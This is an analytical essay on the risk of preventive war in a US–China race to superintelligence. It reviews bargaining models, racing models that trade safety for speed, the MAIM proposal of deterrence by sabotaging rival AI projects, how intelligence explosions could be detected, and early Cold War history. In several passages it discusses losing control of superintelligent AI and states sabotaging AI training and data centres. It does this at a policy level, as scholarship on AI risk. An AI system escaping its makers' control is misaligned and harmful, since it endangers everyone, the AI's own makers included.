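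If the declining state's chance of winning will fall only to 40 per cent, the rival could get 5 by fighting later and would leave the declining state 5. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to the declining state, and it has no reason to attack. The two states are equally hostile in both cases, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the war.

| What the declining state expects | Fighting now | Best credible peace | Outcome |
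|---|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning falls to 40 per cent | 4 | 5.5 | Peace |
| Its chance falls to 10 per cent at once | 4 | 2.8 | War |
| Its chance falls to 10 per cent over four periods, 10 points at a time | 4 | 4.8 | Peace |
| Its chance falls to 10 per cent at once, but war costs each side 3 | 2 | 4.6 | Peace |
| War costs each side 3 now, but the rival will soon be able to win for certain at no cost | 2 | 1 | War |

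The speed of a shift in power matters because a rising state can avoid war by making concessions to the declining state, but it can concede only so much in each period. If power shifts slowly, it can keep making concessions as the declining state's position weakens, whereas a shift within a single period leaves time for only one, which may be too little to prevent war. For this reason, an intelligence explosion would be dangerous even if developing the same capabilities over twenty years would not be.

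The last two rows show why nuclear weapons matter so much in this argument. A high cost of war normally keeps the peace. But a state that expects AI to take away its ability to retaliate also expects the cost of war to disappear for its rival, which would then have no reason to concede anything. Even that state would do better to give in than to fight if the cost of war now were more than 4. The cost of a full nuclear war would presumably be much higher.

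### How well AI fits the theory

Both states in the example know what will happen, but a government watching a rival's AI laboratories would know much less. If it thought its chance of winning might either fall to 10 per cent or stay at 50, attacking would be the better choice only if it was more than two-thirds sure of the fall. Most of the acceleration in Chan and colleagues' 17-month example comes late, so the government might not be that sure until most of the time for stopping the loop had passed.

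*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. One reason is that AI research has no clear equivalent to the point when a bomb programme has enough fissile material for a weapon, so it is not obvious when to strike. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is more confident that China could monitor American progress, because American projects probably can't keep Chinese spies out. It also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Chinese intelligence might therefore learn exactly what an American laboratory was doing and still not see it as a threat.

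RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past shifts in power, concludes that uncertainty about what advanced AI will bring could strengthen the pressure to act or discourage leaders from taking great risks. Rendall and colleagues add that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capability. Each side could therefore believe that it would win a war. This is Fearon's problem of private information, which adds to the commitment problem. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether this period of uncertainty or the race itself is the greater danger.

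A rival would also have to believe that the lead will be decisive. One estimate accompanying Delaney's essay gives a less than 10 per cent chance that a state would gain a decisive strategic advantage from being the only one with superintelligence, partly because a nuclear state's ability to retaliate would be hard to destroy. If leaders agree with that estimate, the shift they fear is closer to the fall to 40 per cent than to the fall to 10 per cent.

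The war in the example permanently decides who holds the prize, but an attack on AI development might not. Bombing data centres, for instance, would leave a country with its researchers and algorithms. Suppose that the declining state loses 1 by carrying out sabotage, faces no retaliation and only postpones the fall to 10 per cent. Postponing it by one period leaves the state with about 2.5, less than the 2.8 it would get by doing nothing. Postponing it by two periods leaves it with about 3.2, so sabotage is worthwhile only if the delay is long enough. The delay also has to be long compared with the time the attacker needs to catch up or negotiate.

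If states would go to war because they can't make binding promises, a device that made their promises binding would remove the reason for war. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that special hardware for AI chips might help states give one another two kinds of assurance. The first is that AI will not significantly change the balance of power. The second allows the balance to change but guarantees that a state's AI development won't threaten other countries' sovereignty, particularly by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The second is less demanding, and it matches the last row of the table, where the danger comes from the loss of deterrence. But the guarantee would have to withstand attempts to defeat it by the AI it was meant to restrain.

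### When a preventive attack would pay

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that states are more likely to attack to *preserve* a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

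The state that is ahead may have more reason to attack than the state that is behind, contrary to the usual picture, in which the country that is behind strikes out of desperation. The bargaining example suggests one reason. Suppose that a state with a monopoly on AGI has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, which will fall to 50 per cent when its rival gets AGI too. Fighting now is worth 8 to it and peace 6.4, so it gains 1.6 by fighting. The state whose chance falls from 50 to 10 per cent gains only 1.2, although the fall is the same size. The monopolist's AI might also reduce its losses in an attack and make success more likely, whereas the state without AGI would be attacking a rival that was already pulling ahead. If the United States led, the greater danger might be an American attack on China's laboratories.

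Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025) quotes the four variables in RAND's later version of the paper: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The fourth variable includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without fighting. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also think the changes will be rapid and the first country to build AGI will keep its advantage. If armies and economies absorb AI slowly, countries that are behind have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

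These beliefs could be wrong, which makes advising governments awkward. As Clark points out, explaining how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely, but leaving leaders uninformed isn't an attractive policy either.

Burdette and Demelash recommend building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres to make attacks less effective. This would help once the data centres were finished, but during construction it would give a rival already considering an attack a reason to attack sooner. It would also do nothing to reduce the rival's fear of what the data centres will produce.

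Their finding of a low probability is a judgement about how leaders would weigh these variables. It can't be checked against past races to AGI because there have been none, and even a low probability of war between nuclear powers might be too high.

### Cutting safety to win

A government that fears falling behind can try to win the race instead of attacking, and it may take risks with its own AI to do so. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in their model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster that would harm everyone.

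Suppose two teams know each other's capability and regard losing as no better than disaster. If the leader is 0.3 ahead, the follower will give up all its safety to catch up. The leader can keep a safety level of up to 0.3 and still win, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the leader is only 0.05 ahead, the chance is 95 per cent. More teams and greater hostility between them generally make disaster more likely too.

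Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's progress. A team that knows its rival is close behind also knows that being careful could lose it the race. This conflicts with the usual advice for preventing wars, which is to share information. Sharing could correct a false fear that a rival is about to dominate, but if it showed that the race was close, each side might take fewer precautions.

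The model assumes that each team can choose any level of safety and that disaster is no worse for a team than victory by its most hated rival. Later models drop the second assumption. If losing control of AI is worse than losing the race, a state may prefer not to race.

### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind such a race are also reasons not to run it. They assume, without arguing for either point, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

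They reason that the advantage would be decisive only if military capability grew so quickly that other states couldn't keep up, and if superintelligence undermined nuclear deterrence. A rival that expected this would have a strong reason to attack before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Good security wouldn't solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't steal the results. If it could steal them, the race would give the United States no lasting lead.

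Katzke and Futerman identify three ways a race could avoid a serious risk of war, and reject all three. A rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race against it. The US project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably give it away. Or the rival might think it had a good chance of winning, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

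The argument about an unaware rival is the weakest of these. An American government might want to race now because it expects China to become aware later, and the scepticism that IAPS reports among influential Chinese would give the United States some time. The whole argument also applies only to people who assume a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

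Winning the race would bring further dangers. AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one state a decisive advantage, so there would be little time to work out how to control it. If its makers did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI would have power over their own country as well as its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was supposed to protect.

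Because of these dangers, they call the choice a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but then racing would never make sense.) In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does better by racing whatever the other does.

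With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. That threshold is very low, and it depends mostly on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, each state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better to race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. People who disagree about whether a race is inevitable largely disagree about how much a state would gain by racing alone.

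Even a government that would prefer mutual restraint may race if it has too little trust in its rival. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that thinks that racing carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If the government considers these outcomes equally bad, it will race. Reliable inspections could change its decision by lowering its estimate of the risk from China.

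### Four strategic worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how much two states would have to fear losing control of AI before they chose to pause. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*. Racing brings a 15 per cent chance that the winner loses control, and pausing brings none. But racing is faster, so if two equal states are both pausing, one can raise its chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent by racing instead.

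That last figure applies to what Roussel and colleagues call informed enemies, who have little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence and for whom the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1). Their formulas give these payoffs to one of two equally capable states:

| Choices | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
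| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

If *C* is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. If *C* is 3, in the world they call Trust, each state does better by doing whatever its rival does, so the outcome depends on trust, as in Katzke and Futerman's game. If *C* is 10, in the world they call Safe Harmony, each state does better by pausing, whatever its rival does.

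The fourth world, Subversion, can arise only if one state is ahead. The frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk catastrophe, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best hope of overtaking.

A capability gap raises the level of *C* needed for a mutual pause, but makes the pause more secure once *C* is high enough. Between equals, a mutual pause is stable once *C* is above about 1.6, but a mutual race is also stable until *C* reaches about 8.9. If the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, enough for an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause, the laggard will not join a pause until *C* is above about 3.6. Above that level, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, so a mutual pause no longer depends on trust.

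States need less fear of catastrophe to sustain a pause if losing the race is less harmful to them. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, the threshold for a stable pause between equals falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires lowers the threshold by nearly the same amount, because a sprint is then less likely to bring victory.

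Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. Their evidence includes a 2023 letter calling for a pause, signed by more than 30,000 people, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. The letter and declaration show that many people are worried, but not that any head of government considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Two members of the group work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

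A "pause" in this model is closer to slow, very careful development than to a moratorium, because even if both states pause, one of them still wins the race, safely. Under a real moratorium neither state would win, which might make it less attractive to the frontrunner. The model also gives states only one decision and no chance to react later. Most importantly for the question of war, states can't attack in the model, so it can't show when a laggard that could neither win nor trust the frontrunner might choose sabotage.

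Other researchers have reached related results. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) weighs the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks of accelerating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate during the race, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Like the four worlds, both analyses depend on how leaders compare a shared catastrophe with defeat by a rival.

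### Three risks, and the case for a clear lead

Rendall and colleagues combine the two bodies of theory. A country that races to superintelligence might lose the race or provoke a war, or humanity might lose control of the AI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but loss of control is new and could leave every country worse off, including the winner.

They think a race could lead to war even if nobody planned a preventive attack. Armed forces might automate more of their decisions, leaving people less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let AI decide when to launch. They are less certain about deliberate attacks. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles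 in Cuba in 1962, and leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was plainly going through an intelligence explosion. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Some people think a race would be safer if one side were clearly ahead. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up some of its advantage for safety, for example by taking extra time during an intelligence explosion to work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend). The United States could then, he argued, use its strength to set up an international safety regime. *Racing to the Precipice* supports the first part of this argument, because the leader in its model can take more precautions the further ahead it is. So does the four-worlds model,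 in which a frontrunner with a large lead is more willing to pause.

Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. Even if it could, an American monopoly on superintelligence might allow a dictator to take power in the United States. The government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

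A large capability gap may also give the leader less time than it seems to. In the earlier example of two rivals four months apart, the leader could pause for only four months to work on safety before the follower caught up, however large the gap had become. Automated researchers might do a lot of safety work in that time, but people might then have to check much of it.

Under the theory of preventive war, the lead that makes the frontrunner feel safe enough to slow down also gives its rival a reason to attack. Narrowing the lead to reassure the rival would put pressure on both to cut corners on safety. The frontrunner might avoid this dilemma if it could prove that it was slowing down and would not use its advantage, but rising states find it hard to make such promises credible.

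Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story that it is racing "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, an American sprint could prompt China to start racing. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on how to keep AI under control, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing could make an accident less likely, but a country would still have reason to fear a rival's AI that worked as intended.

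## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI can also try to deter the rival from going too far by threatening to sabotage its work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect such threats to produce a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

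### Why success and failure both threaten a rival

If the United States tried to build superintelligence before anyone else and kept control of the result, it might be able to dominate China. If it lost control, the AI might endanger everyone, including China. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no major power would accept either outcome, so rivals would disable the project before it was finished. Even allies would have a reason to object, because a sincere promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not stop the United States from losing control of it.

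States would probably begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as interfering with a model's training. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep deterrence by sabotage from ending in war. Governments would tell one another which projects they would attack and how, and learn to distinguish those projects from ordinary AI services. They would put large data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that sabotage became impossible. This last measure would be hard for governments to carry out, because the same strategy aims to keep advanced AI away from terrorists, so security would have to be good enough to stop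 terrorists and criminals but not a major power.

### A prediction and a policy

MAIM is both a prediction that states will deter each other by threatening sabotage by default and a recommendation that they do so deliberately. Someone could accept the prediction but recommend better defences against sabotage, or reject it because they think governments are ignoring the danger, and urge them to start making threats.

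In a review for IAPS, Oscar Delaney splits the prediction into three claims. He gives a probability of about 70 per cent that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If it does so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The probability that all three happen is therefore about 25 per cent. A reader who commented on the review estimated about 60 per cent, but was counting milder sabotage. Persistent hacking of AI companies is much more likely than a campaign that delays American AI by half a year.

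The first claim doesn't seem to be true yet. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They expect gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Their view could change quickly if AI began to improve much faster.

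Whether MAIM is a good policy depends on what it would replace. Delaney compares a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a joint slowdown enforced by threats, and an uninterrupted American race. Someone might accept a considerable risk of war to get a long delay if they think AI will almost certainly escape control without one, but they would not if they expect alignment to go well or strongly object to sharing the future with China's government.

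### What a threat needs in order to deter

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against a checklist from deterrence theory. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours stopping the development of advanced AI well before superintelligence.) The conditions on its list, with the addition of the last one below, come to this:

1. The rival can recognise the line it must not cross.
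2. The threatening state can detect a crossing in time to act.
3. The threatening state is willing to attack, and the rival believes it.
4. The attack would do enough damage to make crossing the line a bad choice.
5. A state that stays behind the line can expect not to be attacked.

Nuclear deterrence meets these conditions fairly well. A missile attack is unmistakable, satellites and radar can detect it, and enough weapons would survive to retaliate. A state that doesn't attack has little reason to expect retaliation.

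### Where the line would be

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which he calls an intelligence recursion. The number no longer helps much, because Anthropic already has tens of thousands of agents at work. The line therefore depends on whether people are still involved in the research, and that can change gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this the salami-slicing problem. A state that advances in small steps never gives its rival a clear occasion to attack.

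Moving the line earlier would forbid many ordinary products. MIRI points out that a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, and that its developers can't reliably predict by how much.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout is a single event that everyone would notice, whereas research becomes automated through many small changes. Rivals may also have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Delaney's review gives a better example. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but the risk probably makes it more cautious.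 Uncertainty might slow an AI project in the same way, although its leaders still wouldn't know when to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that early sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far. For that to work, the rival has to recognise the sabotage and have some idea who was responsible. Yet they also say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the attacker, because the risk of losing a project deters states anyway. Both claims can be true of different attacks, but a rival cannot learn what limit it has crossed from a malfunction it cannot explain.

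### Detecting a loop that runs on software

A software-driven intelligence explosion needs no new buildings. A company could start one by switching chips from serving customers to running AI researchers. The data centre would look the same from a satellite and might use about as much power as before.

The useful evidence would be inside the company: how it divides its chips, how many agents it runs, and whether it is keeping its best model for its own use. Spies or hackers might find this out. Customers might notice a shortage of capacity, but a popular new product can also cause one.

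Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that monitoring rivals by counting chips and data centres could lead to both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though Chinese companies increasingly publish their models. Arnold also expects states to spread false information about their progress, and notes that a spy who can judge how far a rival has come can probably also steal its work.

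Even with good access, a state might not be able to tell precisely how fast a rival's AI research is progressing. With Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only estimate that progress was between about 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, progress takes about eight months to accelerate from 1.3 to 3 times its earlier pace.

The same example gives a rough idea of how much warning a rival would have before progress became ten times as fast as at the start:

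| Pace that convinces the rival | When the leader reaches it | Warning with current information | Warning with information three months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the starting pace | Month 9.5 | 7.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 times | Month 12.7 | 4.5 months | 6 weeks |
| 5 times | Month 15.2 | 8 weeks | None |

The example assumes strong feedback, with λ at 1.40. If λ were 0.5 and *r* stayed the same, the warning times in the third column would be about two and a half times as long. A government needs time to agree on what is happening and prepare a response, so eight weeks might be too short for anything except an operation it had already planned.

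Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, months to years pass between full automation and superintelligence. That may be right, but a rival's warning time starts only when it becomes convinced that full automation has begun, which could be long after it does. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a false alarm does more harm if the policy is to attack.

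False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in a given month that a rival has crossed the line, and that intelligence analysts notice 90 per cent of crossings but also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of months without one. Only about 15 per cent of alarms would then be correct.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to make rivals accept inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can start with espionage and add verification later. That is a reasonable start if spies can see enough, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that security at most AI laboratories is lax. The approach will work less well if companies improve their security before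 governments agree on inspections.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND don't find the threat credible. As Mazarr recounts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

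The victim could also deter the attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination later than nuclear war now. A missile strike would be riskier still, because the United States apparently couldn't rule out a nuclear warhead on any of China's long-range missiles.

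Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology is already the job of intelligence agencies and cyber commands. They also expect attitudes to more drastic action to change as officials grasp what superintelligence would mean, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their first point is persuasive for hacking and covert sabotage, which need no change in how governments think. But a government might come to see superintelligence as more dangerous and still think it too risky to bomb a nuclear power's data centres.

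Security teams can do most to prevent the kinds of sabotage that states are most willing to attempt, so better security would also leave mainly the more dangerous options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

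Deterrence theorists distinguish between denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and punishment, which harms whoever takes the action even if it succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is meant to work by denial. MIRI doubts that sabotage would work, because developers watch training closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. An attack on the chips would have to reach different kinds of equipment at many sites before anyone stopped the attack. Wildeford and Delaney add that companies could rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or put their most important sites underground.

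A software-driven loop would be particularly hard to stop, because its algorithms would survive an attack on its chips. Suppose an attack in month 12 of the 17-month example destroyed half of the leader's chips and halved the speed of its research. The remaining five months of progress would take ten. Even without retaliation, a rival seven months behind, the average Chinese lag in Epoch AI's data, would still finish two months after the leader.

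Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. They argue that the largest data centres are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat, and that states could cut off supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. Defending against these measures would take money and effort away from research. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because it would slow that state down and reveal its intentions.

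The point about supplies is weaker against a leader that already has enough chips for the loop. The argument about usefulness is sound, but it gives up the original promise of deterrence. If sabotage only delays a project, a state that expects to dominate the world may well decide to put up with it. To deter that state, the threat would have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which MIRI thinks would carry a much greater danger of uncontrolled escalation.

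### Sparing a state that holds back

A threat gives a state a reason to stop only if stopping leaves it better off than being attacked. Rehman and his colleagues argue that MAIM does not meet this condition, because a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. A threatened state might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja would limit the threat to especially risky methods, above all full automation of research. A state could then keep developing AI in other ways without being attacked. This answers the objection if both sides can tell permitted research from forbidden research. If they can't, a cautious state might be sabotaged anyway and conclude that it gained nothing from its caution.

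Another difficulty is that a state that is behind has a reason to keep sabotaging its rival even after the rival slows down, because sabotage helps it catch up. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, which would make its offer easier to believe. Each government would still need a way to verify that the other was complying.

### The missing second strike

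Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival builds superintelligence, since a rival with superintelligence might be able to block any sabotage. A nuclear state doesn't have to strike early to protect itself if it can still retaliate after an attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr conclude that whichever side reached superintelligence first would have a veto over the other's threat. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side anxiously watches the other for signs that time is running out.

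*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the attacker's loss from striking even if the strike succeeds. With I at 1 and D at 100, the prize must be worth more than about 12 to justify a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success, but more than 910 if the chance is 10 per cent. Secure submarines keep π low, which makes waiting safe.

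In the model, the state that comes second in the race to AGI loses everything if the leader's AI works as intended, and shares in the catastrophe if it doesn't. Because waiting isn't safe, fear of catastrophe does little to hold either state back.

If a state were confident it could sabotage its rival in time, waiting would be much safer and the race would look more like the nuclear case. That confidence would require good detection and effective attacks, the two conditions MAIM has most trouble meeting.

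Hendrycks and Khoja consider the nuclear comparison a teaching aid and say that critics take it too seriously. MAIM relies on preemptively disabling a project rather than on retaliation, and it only has to last some years, until states have built something more verifiable. They are right that a policy can work without resembling nuclear deterrence. But without the comparison, they lose the main reason to expect a threat of sabotage to be stable. They also say that rational states will inevitably escalate if they don't take cooperative measures, and that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. By their account, stability therefore depends less on the threat than on the communication and inspections meant to accompany it.

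### Earlier lines and stronger defences

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments can watch factories and construction sites more easily than they can watch software, and they would have years to respond instead of weeks. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Such a line may also come too late to prevent a software-driven explosion if the leading companies already have enough chips to run millions of automated researchers.

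Two proposals from RAND researchers reject mutual sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Under this plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, each country would also gather better intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect its society and AI industry against attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter military uses of AI as they appear. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down.

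Mazarr's proposal depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no state suddenly becomes vulnerable. If an intelligence explosion gave one side a large lead in capability within months, defences might not improve fast enough, and a promise not to attack would be hard to keep.

Resilience could also look threatening to a government that believed in MAIM. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities so that nobody can disable them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which hardens its projects while refusing to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice and China's government shared Hendrycks and Khoja's view, China might see American defences as preparation for a bid for dominance.

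## Historical cases and war games

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too. The theory of preventive war predicts that war is more likely in this situation, when a strong state's advantage over a hostile rival is about to shrink. Some Americans wanted to attack while the advantage lasted, but no president did.

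### What the advocates of preventive war proposed

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that many of the advocates of preventive war were officers who had worked on strategic bombing. They believed that no defence could stop every bomber, so the only sure way to prevent an atomic attack was to destroy the enemy's bombers and factories first. In 1948 Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had helped evaluate the atomic tests at Bikini, argued in a classified memo for a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons.

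In a 1947 report on the air war against Japan, General Orvil Anderson argued that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended to destroy the United States, so destroying that force is self-defence. By the same reasoning, a government that feared superintelligence could call a rival's construction of a data centre an act of war.

The idea reached the White House. A board chaired by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in December 1947 that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider such a change in policy and marked the relevant paragraphs for him, but acknowledged that the decision was political. One proposal would have made it the president's legal duty to order atomic "retaliation" before an attack occurred,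 in order to prevent it.

The most public appeals for preventive war came in 1950, a year after the Soviet Union's first nuclear test had ended the American monopoly. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said that the United States should be willing to start a war to force others to cooperate for peace. Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the Air Force removed him from his post.

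Historians disagree about how widespread such thinking was. According to Gentile, the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie recalled that before 1950 preventive war was a live issue for "a very small but earnest minority". Marc Trachtenberg, who studied American fears of losing nuclear superiority between 1949 and 1954 in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89), came to believe that the impulse was much stronger than most scholars had realised. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), two of the three reviewers of a later book of his think he makes a little too much of preventive war, and Betts objects that he neglects the difference between preventive and pre-emptive attacks. Jervis doubts that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg makes them look, because they often improvise under pressure. Officials' writings about preventive war are therefore an uncertain guide to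 what they would have done.

### Why it never became policy

Advocates of a preventive attack could not say exactly what should trigger it. Gentile asks whether Soviet talk of defeating capitalism would have been enough, or whether the United States should have waited for the first Soviet bomb. Such an attack also went against a strong American belief that the country should never strike first. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war doesn't prevent anything "except peace".

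An attack probably wouldn't have worked, either. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population behind the war. As Holloway describes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the American war plan approved that December assumed that bombing would not stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Allies would have had to hold Britain and North Africa and fight their way back, as they had in the Second World War.

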